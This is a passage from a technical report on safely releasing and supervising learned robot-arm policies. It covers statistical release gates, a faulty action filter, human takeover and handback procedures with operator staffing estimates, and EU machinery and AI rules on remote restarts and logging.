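or less than half of what it was. A team can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with one fixed release that it trusts.

An average can also hide a complete failure. If an arm handles twelve kinds of housing equally often and a new version always drops one kind, the success rate falls by only about 8%. Both rules would accept this version if they used the success rate instead of the reward. The gate therefore needs a separate result for each kind of housing and a separate limit on dropped housings.

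### How many episodes it takes to notice a fall from 95% to 90%

Suppose the old version places the housing correctly in 95% of episodes and the new one in 90%. This doubles the number of failures, so a team would certainly want to know before release. *Statistical primer*, a guide to planning medical studies, gives the usual formula for the number of trials needed in each group:

*n* = [*z*₁ √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

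Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average, 0.925. With *z*₁ = 1.960, the test finds a difference between two equally good versions only 5% of the time. With *z*₂ = 0.842, it has an 80% chance of noticing the fall. The result is

*n* = (1.960 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3708)² / 0.05² ≈ 435

episodes for each version, or 870 in all. If an episode and the reset after it take two minutes, that is 29 hours of work for one arm.

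Thirty episodes per version are far too few for this purpose. On average, the old version would fail 1.5 times and the new one 3 times, and the new version would have a 31% chance of failing no more often than the old one. Thirty episodes per version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate only if the new version succeeds in about 67% of episodes or fewer.

Larger robot studies also run fewer than 435 trials per policy and condition. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 200 trials per policy and condition for nearly every simulated task, enough to detect a fall in success rate from 95% to 90% slightly less than half the time. On real robots, 10 to 60 trials are common, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). For success rates near 90%, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of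 error of about 19 percentage points with 10 trials and 6 points with 100.

### Getting by with fewer episodes

If the old version has been in use for months, the team may already know its success rate and need to test only the new one. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's handbook, covers this case. With the same error rates as before, the new version needs about 185 episodes. The old rate has to come from the same task under the same conditions, so a rate measured on last year's housings can't be used.

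The team can also start both versions from the same positions and compare the results in pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, states that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. The number needed depends on how often the two versions get different results from the same start. To detect the fall from 95% to 90%, the team needs about 250 pairs if the results differ in 8% of pairs. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the results differ in 14% of pairs and the team needs almost 440 pairs, so pairing does not reduce the number of trials.

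Even an unchanged policy doesn't always get the same result from the same starting state. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) ran one policy twice in simulation from the same 100 starting states, and 22 episodes ended differently, though the total number of successes happened to be the same.

A third way to save episodes is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This needs a test designed for repeated checks, because each extra check of an ordinary test is another opportunity for a false positive. In Yu's calculations, checking an ordinary test with an intended error rate of 5% after every batch of episodes led to a new version being wrongly promoted 16.1% of the time.

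Snyder and colleagues developed a test that allows a check after every pair of trials. To look for a loss, the evaluator starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each pair by

1 + ξ(*r*_old − *r*_new)

where *r* is each version's result between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software sets from earlier trials. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new version fails multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old version fails halves it. At a score of 20, the evaluator can stop and conclude that the new version is worse. If it is in fact just as good, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however many times the evaluator looks.

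The test also accepts graded results, such as the share of subtasks completed, and these reduced the number of trials the most. On five simulated tasks, a fixed plan took 2,000 trials. Snyder and colleagues needed 1,280 with the best method for pass-or-fail results, from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), and 598 with graded results. On five real-robot tasks, the numbers were 500, 376 and 286. Graded results don't always favour the safer version, though. A policy that carries the housing most of the way and then drops it may score better than one that never picks it up.

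### What to do when the tests are inconclusive

The gate in the experiment releases a new version unless it measures a loss of more than 10%. Many slightly worse versions will get through if there are too few episodes to show that they are worse.

Yu tested the opposite approach on eight saved versions of a policy from one training run. A new version had to beat the current one by at least 12 percentage points to replace it. This rule promoted a version that wasn't really better only about once in a thousand runs, but it also rejected real improvements. The versions it selected succeeded in 50% of episodes on tasks kept aside for the final check, while taking the last version would have given 60%. The last version was the best because the policy improved steadily during training. If a late round had made the policy worse, the rule would probably have looked better.

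For a robot that handles heavy parts, it is better to test whether the new version could be unacceptably worse. If both versions really succeed 95% of the time, a team needs about 235 episodes of each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new one is at most 5 percentage points worse. If the result is unclear, the old version stays in use. The team doesn't have to show that the new version succeeds more often, which matters when an update is meant to make the robot faster or support a new camera.

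The old version also needs a fresh test each time. In another of Yu's experiments, one version scored 63% in 100 episodes and became the one later versions had to beat, and none did. Over 1,200 episodes, its success rate was 56.5%. The gate in the damaged-version experiment avoids this problem by testing both versions again for every decision.

### An action filter that prevented violations by stopping the robot

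The same study tested an action filter, ordinary software that checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks the unsafe ones. The filter limited speed and kept the gripper inside a box-shaped workspace and out of a forbidden zone. It also had a force limit, but this was calculated from the commanded motion rather than from measured contact, so it acted as a second speed limit. Near the edge of the workspace, the filter removed only the part of an action that pointed outward, but near the forbidden zone it replaced the whole action with zeros.

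The researchers ran each of six tasks for 50 episodes with the filter and 50 without it. In both cases they inserted bursts of unsafe commands, such as commands to move too fast or toward the nearest boundary.

| Task | Violations without filter | Violations with filter | Reduction | Actions discarded whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% |
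| Stack two objects | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Sort several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-armed peg task | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% |

On the five one-armed tasks, the filter prevented 98% to 100% of violations and took about 0.03 milliseconds per action. But the robot completed no episodes of any task while the filter was on. The filter discarded nearly every action, as the last column shows, so the arm hardly moved and could neither break many limits nor finish a task. On the two-armed task, the filter was less effective because it tracked only the first arm, so the second could leave the workspace without being detected.

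The success rates alone are weak evidence against the filter. Even without it, the four tasks run with untrained networks never succeeded, and neither did stacking, which used a trained network. Only the two-armed task ever succeeded, and the filter lowered its rate from 2% to zero, a difference of one episode in 50. The share of discarded actions is much stronger evidence, because no policy can work if the filter cancels 98% of its commands.

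One cause was a misplaced forbidden zone. The zone was a square that extended 5 centimetres to each side of the simulator's origin, and the filter added a margin of 8 centimetres all round. Together they covered a square 26 centimetres wide in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. Running a recording of a successful episode through the filter, before any test with unsafe commands, checks for this error. If the filter blocks actions known to be good, the zone or the margin is wrong.

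The other fault was a missing position signal. In the original evaluation program, the filter looked up the gripper's position under a name that the simulator's software never filled in, so it used the default value, (0, 0, 0). That point lies inside the forbidden zone, so the filter blocked every action wherever the gripper really was. A check for this fault compares the position the filter receives with the position the robot reports, and raises an error if either is missing.

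A team needs both checks. If engineers moved the zone but left the signal missing, the filter might let the recorded episode through. But it would still evaluate each action as if the gripper were at the origin, so it could let the real gripper enter the new zone. The test in the table used correct positions, so the misplaced zone alone was enough to stop the robot. The researchers did not measure the effect of the missing signal with the zone in the right place.

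Neither fault showed up in the original evaluation because it recorded only violations, blocked actions and computing time. A filter that blocks every action scores very well on violations. An acceptance test should therefore also compare the success rate with and without the filter, using a policy that succeeds often enough for a drop to be visible. The filter was inactive during the experiment with damaged versions, so its faults do not affect the results for the gate and the rollback.

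### What four simulated runs leave open about a fleet

The 12 damaged versions provide less evidence than 12 independent cases would, because the three in each run went into the same robot as it continued to learn. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, has the same problem with consecutive jobs that depend on each other, and it calls for statistics that treat the run as the unit or allow for the dependence. Counted by run, the gate had no misses in four, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a miss in up to 53% of runs. If the 12 versions were independent, the limit would be 22% of versions. Rollback failed in one of the four runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is from below 1% to about 81%.

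These figures apply only to damage like that from random noise in all the weights, which makes a policy worse at everything. Retraining on new data may instead improve most skills and ruin one. They also don't cover a mismatch between the parts of a release, such as old weights with a new playback rate. A gate that tests the policy in a simulator with the correct rate would miss that fault, but a rollback rule might catch it once the robot was at work.

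The gate also can't reveal a fault that the old and new versions share, such as the fixed timetable, because it compares them under the same timetable. In related runs with the same arrangement, one network often inserted the peg, but the timetable then gave control to the next network, which usually undid the insertion. When the researchers let the successful network keep control until the end, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 26.7% without any retraining.

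Relying on rollback does more damage as the number of robots grows. Suppose 50 arms each complete 30 episodes before anyone compares their results, and a bad version causes one extra dropped housing in every ten episodes. By then the arms have dropped 150 extra housings. The gate uses 60 test episodes whether the fleet has one arm or fifty. A canary release to two arms would reduce the damage, but 60 episodes would again be too few for the team to notice a small loss.

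A real fleet's results also fall for reasons unrelated to software, such as a supplier changing the surface of the housings, a gripper pad wearing out or somebody moving a lamp. Rolling back wouldn't help in these cases and could remove an update that was working. The rollback rule had no false triggers in the simulator, but the task never changed there, so its rate of false rollbacks in a factory remains unknown. If some arms still run the old version on the same housings, the team can compare the two groups before rolling back. A new surface or a change in the lighting should affect both groups, while a bad update should affect only the arms that received it.

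## Handing control from the robot to a remote human operator

Rolling back the software doesn't free a housing that is already wedged in its fixture. Someone has to move the robot's arm, often by remote control, and having one operator per robot is expensive. An operator who supervises several robots can't watch them all closely, so the software has to alert the operator at the right moment and transfer control without making the problem worse.

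### ARMADA calls a person when its detector raises an alarm

In most earlier systems that combine a learned policy with human corrections, a person watches one robot full time. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) replaces that person's watching with a failure monitor called FLOAT, which compares the policy's internal features during the current episode with those from 50 human demonstrations of the task. FLOAT pairs moments in the episode with moments in each demonstration to minimize the total mismatch, and its score is the mismatch with the closest demonstration. The alarm threshold comes from successful runs.

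When the score crosses the threshold, the software places a request in a queue. The oldest request goes to an idle operator, who steers the arm with a haptic device, a handle that can push back against the operator's hand. Yu and colleagues don't specify how the robot holds its load in the meantime or how long it may wait.

Some failures are hard or impossible for a remote operator to fix. A mug that has fallen on its side is hard to pick up even with a person steering the gripper, and nobody can gather spilled marbles with it. ARMADA can therefore "rewind". The arm returns to the most recent moment at which the score was at most 20% of its current value. A person then restores the scene by hand, so the system still needs somebody near the robot.

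The tests covered four tasks on real arms: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95%, accuracy being the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. A separate comparison gives 94.5% for the marbles and 80.2% for the mug. These figures can't come from the same runs as the overall average, because the other two tasks would then have to average above 100%. With the mug, FLOAT detected 78% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of successful episodes.

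After two rounds of retraining on the collected data, ARMADA's success rate had risen by an average of 25.9 percentage points. This was more than four times the gain of Sirius, an earlier system with full-time supervision. The paper's "4×" refers to this gain rather than the success rate itself. The rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, since rewinding needs people.

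In the only experiment that used several robots at once, three arms folded towels in 20-minute sessions and produced more than twice as much human intervention data as a single arm. Because of the detector, the operator didn't need to watch the arms, but each one still failed at times, so the operator spent more time intervening than with a single arm.

### Six steps from request to return

A complete handoff has more steps than ARMADA's queue:

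1. Request: the monitor or a person calls for a takeover, and the software records the time and the reason.
2. Safe waiting: the robot discards its remaining actions and holds a state that it can keep until somebody comes.
3. Acceptance: one named operator accepts, and the console shows which robot that operator now controls.
4. Alignment: the software matches the operator's input device to the arm's current posture.
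5. Control: only the operator's commands reach the arm.
6. Return: the operator explicitly gives control back, and the policy starts again from a new image.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses most of this sequence in a system where two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots and can order a takeover with a portable keyboard. The other stays at a virtual-reality station and only steers. After a takeover signal, the robot discards its stale actions and waits until the signal from the VR equipment is live. Control then passes to the person at the station. In a factory it would be safer to require a button press as well, because the headset can be live while its wearer is looking at the wrong robot.

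HELP has a separate state in which the robot's software locks the arm and ends the recording so that the floor operator can reach in and rearrange objects. The software lock helps protect against a stray command from the VR station, but a person reaching under a gearbox housing also needs a protective stop that doesn't depend on that software.

Alignment matters most with robot hands. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's glove is open, copying the glove's pose makes the robot open its hand. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, saw this happen repeatedly on a two-armed robot with human-like hands, which dropped tools or let go of the drill's trigger when control switched directly. The remedy is to copy only the operator's movement since the takeover. In its simplest form, for a takeover at time *t*₀, the command is

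*q*(*t*) = *q*_robot(*t*₀) + [*q*_operator(*t*) − *q*_operator(*t*₀)]

At the moment of takeover the bracketed term is zero, so the robot stays as it is. Li and colleagues use a more elaborate version based on fingertip movements. On a task with a small clip, it reduced the average jump in the command by 99.8%, but the operator's fingers and the robot's no longer match exactly. Operators pressed a drill's trigger in 8 of 10 trials with this method and in all 10 with direct copying.

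Other systems make sure the operator's input is aligned with the robot before the switch. The software in *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) does not switch control until the operator's pose is within fixed tolerances of the robot's. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), motors move a small desktop arm to match the robot's pose while the policy runs, so the arm is already aligned when the operator takes hold of it.

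Returning control to the policy needs as much care as taking it away. The robot arm in *I3L* (2026) discards pending plans both when the operator takes over and when the operator hands control back. After the operator hands control back, the arm holds still until the policy has computed a new plan from the corrected situation.

### When two parties command the arm, or nobody does

Suppose a fault lets both the policy and the operator command a joint, with their commands alternating every 10 milliseconds. If the policy commands 0.5 radians and the operator commands 0.7, the target jumps by 0.2 radians each time, equivalent to 20 radians per second, and the arm will shake or trip a limit. Averaging the two commands would be smoother but not necessarily safer. If the policy is steering the arm past the left side of a post and the operator is steering it past the right, the average would steer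 it into the post.

The software needs a single switch that determines whose commands reach the arm. *Human-Robot Copilot* continuously computes both the operator's and the learned controller's commands but forwards only one set. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study with 33 participants steering two arms, the handles give a tactile signal when the assistance software takes over, so the operator doesn't have to look for an indicator on a screen.

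Mixing the operator's commands with the policy's can work if the rule for combining them is explicit. Li and colleagues offer a "copilot" mode in which the policy keeps controlling the robot and the operator's wrist movements add small corrections that fade when the operator holds still. This mode suits a slight misalignment but is a poor choice when the policy is acting on a wrong interpretation of the task, because the operator then has to counteract its commands.

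The opposite fault, where neither the operator nor the policy is in control, is easier to overlook. It happens when an operator lets go and assumes that the policy has resumed, but the software still requires the operator to confirm the return. On a braked arm this mostly wastes time, but nobody corrects the grip if it loosens. A lost connection can cause the same gap in the middle of a movement. A watchdog should then stop the arm rather than return control to the policy whose failure led to the call. HELP has a VLA-based module that assists the operator when VR commands arrive late or get lost. That may keep the motion going, but the log has to show which commands came from the person.

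### The time condition

A person can prevent a failure while the robot keeps moving only if

*t*_detect + *t*_notify + *t*_orient + *t*_act + *t*_network ≤ *t*_margin

The terms on the left are the times needed to detect the problem, notify the operator, let the operator understand the scene, make the first correction, and send images and commands over the network. The margin is the time left before harm occurs.

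The robot has to stop before it hands over control, because a remote operator may not be able to act in time. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, half a metre from a fixture in its path, will hit the fixture in 2 seconds. If detection takes 0.3 seconds, notification 0.5, the operator's orientation 5, the first correction 0.5 and the network 0.2, the correction takes effect after 6.5 seconds, which is 4.5 seconds after the collision. With the braking assumed in earlier examples, an automatic stop would bring the arm to rest about half a second after the problem began.

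This will be the usual case, since just getting oriented is likely to take the operator longer than most margins in manipulation. Drivers who take back control from an automated car face a related problem, but the evidence from driving is only an analogy, because a driver is already sitting in the vehicle and facing the road. A remote operator may have been steering a different robot a moment earlier, and has to judge depth and contact from camera images.

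Once the robot has stopped, the time available for a handover depends on how long it can stay stopped safely. An arm with its brakes on and a secure grip can wait for an hour, but a housing that is slipping from the grip may leave only seconds. If the arm has trapped somebody's hand, freeing it should not wait for a remote operator.

Network delay still matters once the operator has control. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 7.5 centimetres before a correction takes effect. To keep that distance below 2 centimetres, the software must limit the arm to about 0.07 metres per second.

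### What happens when people supervise several robots

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the best-known experiment on this, had ten participants supervise three simulated robots that threaded rings onto pegs. A robot calls for help when the state is unfamiliar or when its learned estimate of the chance of success is low. It takes control back only when the policy's proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated risk of failure has fallen below a stricter limit than the one that triggers a call. The gap between the two limits prevents control from switching back and forth.

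The comparison included two other methods that call for help, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. Between calls, participants played a card-matching game. With a fourth method, HG-DAgger, they had no card game and instead watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (constant watching) | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game |
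| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Constant watching did no better than LazyDAgger, although it took the participants' full attention. But calling for help isn't enough to beat it, since SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often and got less done. Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the supervisor as

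*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*)

where *C* is the number of switches to human control, *L* the delay caused by switching there and back, and *I* the number of human actions per intervention. If each switch costs ten time steps (an assumed figure), the burden is about 258 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 455 for SafeDAgger. Without that cost, the figures are 179 and 234. Frequent short interruptions are therefore much more expensive than the time at the controls suggests.

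More recent studies suggest that a person who takes over does not always control the robot better from moment to moment. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot during training. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, which is often later than ideal. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference function that estimates how well each action serves the task.

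Remote operators may find the work easier when they work alongside others. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, asked eight pairs of people to steer a drone and a ground robot in a simulated nuclear plant. A shared display helped the partners keep track of each other, and sitting in the same room helped them regulate their workload. That would favour having operators share a control room over having them work alone at home.

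None of these experiments resembles a full shift. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) allowed each participant only one intervention per mission to keep the results comparable, so its design can't show how a person's attention changes over dozens of calls.

### How many robots one operator can serve

Suppose each robot needs four interventions an hour and each takes two minutes. Ten robots then create

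10 × 4 × 2 = 80 minutes of work per hour

which is more than one person can do. Five robots create 40 minutes, which looks comfortable, but the calls don't arrive at convenient intervals. While the operator is freeing one housing, a second robot may stop, and then a third.

A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the delays. It assumes that each working robot calls an operator at random times, on average four times per hour of work, that interventions vary in length, and that a stopped robot makes no further calls.

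| Staffing | Operator busy | Average wait for an operator | Robots working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 robots, 1 operator | 55% | 1.3 minutes | 4.1 |
| 5 robots, 1 operator, 30 s of orientation per call | 64% | 2.0 minutes | 3.8 |
| 10 robots, 1 operator | 90% | 5.2 minutes | 6.8 |
| 10 robots, 2 operators sharing all calls | 57% each | 0.6 minutes | 8.5 |

With ten robots and one operator, the queue doesn't grow forever, because waiting robots stop making calls. But about a third of the robots stand still at any given time, and the operator hardly gets a break. Two operators sharing ten robots do better than two with five each, since one can help when the other is busy. Either way, a wait of a minute is normal, so every robot needs a waiting state that stays safe for much longer.

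The model also assumes that failures are independent. If a supplier changes the surface of the housings, all ten robots may call the operator within minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests on one robot that ten robots would keep a shared operator busy for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait.

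False alarms add to the operator's work. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its episodes and the monitor performs as FLOAT did on the mug task. In 1,000 episodes, the operator would get about 39 justified calls and 167 unjustified ones. When about four in five calls are false alarms, many people will look less carefully or accept and return control by reflex (alarm fatigue). The acceptance step is then worth little, even though the log records a name and time for every call. A team can watch for this by tracking how long operators look at the scene before handing control back and occasionally checking whether they notice a planted fault.

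### Handing over to a stronger policy or a recovery program

Handing control to another model instead of a person avoids most of these delays. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) tested a handoff from SmolVLA to π0.5, a model about nine times as large. A small probe reads SmolVLA's internal features and estimates the risk of failure. If the risk crosses a threshold, π0.5 takes over at the end of the current ten-action chunk and keeps control for at least three chunks. SmolVLA gets control back once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold. Both models are loaded on the same computer, so the switch doesn't require notifying or orienting anyone.

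In 700 simulated episodes, SmolVLA alone failed 646 times. AEGIS rescued 65 of those episodes, or 10.1%. Two controls used the larger model for a similar share of the time but chose when to use it without the probe's information. They rescued 4.6% and 5.1%, so the probe's timing helped. The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. KAIKAKU's project page, *A Backup Reflex for Physical AI*, describes them as the optimistic end of a range. When the analysis allowed for differences between the computers that ran the simulator, the median lead over the first control fell from 5.4 to 2.5 percentage points.

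A handoff can also spoil a run that was going well. AEGIS failed in 10 of the 54 episodes in which SmolVLA alone would have succeeded. The stronger policy, π0.5, would have rescued only 31.9% of the failures even if it had been in control throughout. Having SmolVLA go back to an earlier point and try again rescued 15.5% without a larger model. On these figures, a backup policy reduces the number of calls to a human operator but doesn't eliminate them.

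*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined automated recovery with human help on four real two-armed stations. A vision-language model checks the camera images. If it finds a problem, such as a ring caught on the tip of a peg, it names a recovery, such as pushing the ring down. A separate recovery policy then has up to 50 seconds to carry it out, after which the vision-language model checks whether the scene is workable again. If it isn't, or if no suitable recovery exists, a light at the station turns red to call the operator. If the task has stalled but nothing is out of place, the system calls the operator straight away.

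Retraining on the collected data raised the average success rate on four tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%, and the recovery policies raised it to 87.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With so few episodes, zero of seven is compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 35%.

In a later 14-minute session on all four stations, people controlled the robots for 11% of the combined station time. That is about 6 minutes of work, or 44% of one person's time. Even with automated recovery, one operator probably could not have served many more than four of these stations.

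Recova is also slow to detect failures. Its model checks for them every 10 seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to return a result, while the policy keeps acting. A problem that begins just after a check may therefore continue for more than 14 seconds before it is detected. That delay is acceptable when a robot is handling mahjong tiles, but not when an arm is pressing a heavy housing into a fixture.

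| | ARMADA | AEGIS | Recova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | monitor's score crosses its threshold | probe's risk estimate crosses its threshold | verdict of a vision-language model, or the operator |
| Deadline | not stated | end of the current chunk | none; up to 50 s for an automated attempt |
| End state | operator steers the arm, after rewinding if necessary | larger model in control | scene restored, or operator in control |
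| Who gives control back | not stated | software, once the risk has fallen | software after a successful check, or the operator |
| Record | episodes kept for training | logs of the simulated runs | who was in control, outcomes, and the model's images and answers with times |

### Interventions as training data

ARMADA, HELP and Recova also use the takeovers to improve the policy. A correction starts from a situation the policy itself led to, and ordinary demonstrations rarely contain such situations. Li and colleagues added one hour of new data to a 20-hour training set. Policies did 19% better on average when that hour consisted of interventions rather than ordinary remote-control recordings, although each result is based on only ten trials per task. The copilot mode generally gave the best data, probably because the robot stayed closer to what the policy would have done.

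The recording has to show whether the human or the policy was in control at every moment. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the foot pedal that transfers control also labels each step as human or automatic. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses an action chunk as a correction only if a person supplied every action in it. Otherwise, a chunk that began just before the takeover would start with the policy's mistake, and retraining would reinforce it.

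Human actions aren't always worth copying either. *Q-OIL* found that 30% to 48% of the human corrections were no better than the robot's own actions, so it recommends using corrections as soft guidance.

Collecting data can conflict with keeping the robot safe. The floor operator in HELP deliberately sets up scenes in which the policy often fails, because those produce the most useful corrections. An operator looking for interesting failures may let a risky movement run a little longer. That is reasonable when the robot is behind a fence and working with foam blocks, but a production operator needs a clear instruction to stop the robot early.

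### What a published intervention rate measures

Most published rates come from research stations like these, so they are weak evidence of how often a robot at a customer's site needs help. They also use different units. Recova's figures give the share of episodes with a takeover, whereas *Reverse to Advance* gives the time spent intervening, which ranged from 21 seconds in a 41-minute test to 42 seconds in a 23-minute one. Staffing depends more on the number of calls per hour and the length of each call. If people step in during 10% of episodes, a robot with two-minute episodes makes 3 calls an hour, but one with 20-second episodes makes 18.

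*Habilis-β* (2026) uses a test that is closer to working conditions. The robot repeats its task for an hour, and people reset the surroundings only when necessary, so small errors can build up. An intervention is counted when a cycle exceeds its time limit or when the operator stops the robot and it can't recover alone. If operator stops weren't counted, a team could improve its figures by leaving out emergency stops.

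A low rate of calls for help can mean that the robot seldom needs help or that its monitor seldom requests it when needed. Gao and colleagues point out that withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety even as it saves labour. A rate of two calls an hour is therefore hard to interpret without the number of failures in the same hour that triggered no call.

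## Who may stop and restart a robot, and who answers for it

A remote operator who can free a wedged housing can often restart the robot too. Suppose an arm works in a fenced cell with a light curtain across the entrance. A technician walks in to straighten a housing, and the curtain triggers a protective stop. Once the technician is past the curtain, its beams are clear again. An operator in a control room 200 kilometres away sees a stopped arm and a clear curtain, but the camera doesn't show the technician standing on the far side of the fixture. The operator resets the stop and restarts the arm, which crushes the technician's hand.

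The remote worker pressed the button, but other people had decided what the camera would show and who could restart the arm. In the European Union, most of the rules for those decisions are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Machines already on the market by then may stay there under the old directive. The regulation exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories.

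### Anyone may stop the arm, but restarting has conditions

Stop commands take priority over start commands. If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for their stop and emergency stop controls. The technician and the remote worker may therefore both stop the arm at any time, but only one of them at a time may start it.

Someone must deliberately operate a control to restart a machine, "whatever the cause" of the stop. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself, but only if this creates no hazardous situation. A robot that pauses because its next action chunk is late, then resumes, relies on this exception.

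The regulation also covers people the operator can't see, and it doesn't exempt remote consoles. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning by sound or light, and people must have time to leave or to prevent the start.

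The cell in the example fails the first two tests, because the camera has a blind spot and the curtain can't detect someone who is already inside. A horn might satisfy the third test. If the technician needs one second to react and then has to walk 3 metres at 1.6 metres per second, the warning must start about three seconds before the arm moves. A scanner covering the floor inside the cell would be better, as would a restart button at the gate, where a person can see the whole cell. Where necessary, the regulation requires that people can control the machine only from set locations.

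### Emergency stops and control systems that evolve

The European Union leaves stop categories to the technical standards. Its regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. This suits a humanoid, which may have to sit down before its power goes off. But the stopping rules don't apply to a machine's "travelling function", which has a separate section requiring safe braking and standstill. So although one button has to stop both a humanoid's arms and its legs, they seem to fall under different sections.

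Stricter rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions.

A safety controller can keep a robot inside its permitted space by limiting its positions, but it can't keep the robot to its assigned task, since the robot could work at the wrong bench without leaving that space.

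The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A policy that goes on learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but many robots run a network whose weights stay fixed between updates. The regulation's recitals exclude software from the rules on outside assessment if it is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A fixed network meets the first condition but fits the second badly, because nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. A maker who plans to retrain the network on the robot's own data would be wise to treat it as self-evolving. According to the recitals, the maker's risk assessment should also cover software updates that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.

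Whatever a robot learns, neither it nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, so a retrained policy must not be able to raise its own force limit.

### Supervising mobile robots from a distance

The rules on remote supervision cover only autonomous mobile machinery, such as an arm on a driverless base or a walking humanoid that works without constant human control. A supervisor may only stop the machine remotely, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The console must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function isn't active.

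If the arm in the example had been mounted on a driverless base, its console would have had to block the restart, because the camera showed only part of the working area. For a fixed arm, only the general rule on danger zones applies, and it leaves more room for argument about what the operator could see.

An operator who steers the robot's hands through a recovery goes beyond those three actions. Under the regulation, a person who guides a machine by remote control is a driver. A machine driven this way must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time, which is in effect a legal requirement for a watchdog. One person can supervise eleven robots while driving a twelfth, so the console has to make clear which robot it is controlling. The regulation does not limit how many robots one person may supervise.

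### What the robot has to log, and for how long

The European Union requires two logs. The first covers "an intervention" and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into service, and it runs for five years after each upload. The second covers safety-related decisions in self-evolving machines, which must keep the data for one year after collecting it. The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.

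It is unclear whether a remote restart counts as an "intervention", because the regulation elsewhere uses the word both for tampering with software and for an operator's work on the machine. The version log covers safety software, so it may leave out the policy that was moving the arm. Neither log has to contain what the remote worker saw on the screen.

Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured technician can't simply ask for them under this regulation.

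### When a robot's AI counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act has its own rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. AI in a product counts as high-risk if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product requires a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The definition excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance, but covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that swings a heavy housing near people could well meet this condition.

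It will usually fail the second one. Industrial robots are on neither of the Machinery Regulation's two lists of products with special assessment procedures, so their makers may assess them without an outside body. The stricter list includes machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. A camera system that learns to recognise people and triggers the protective stop would be on that list. If its network can't evolve, it is still on the other list as a device for detecting people. The maker can then avoid an outside assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

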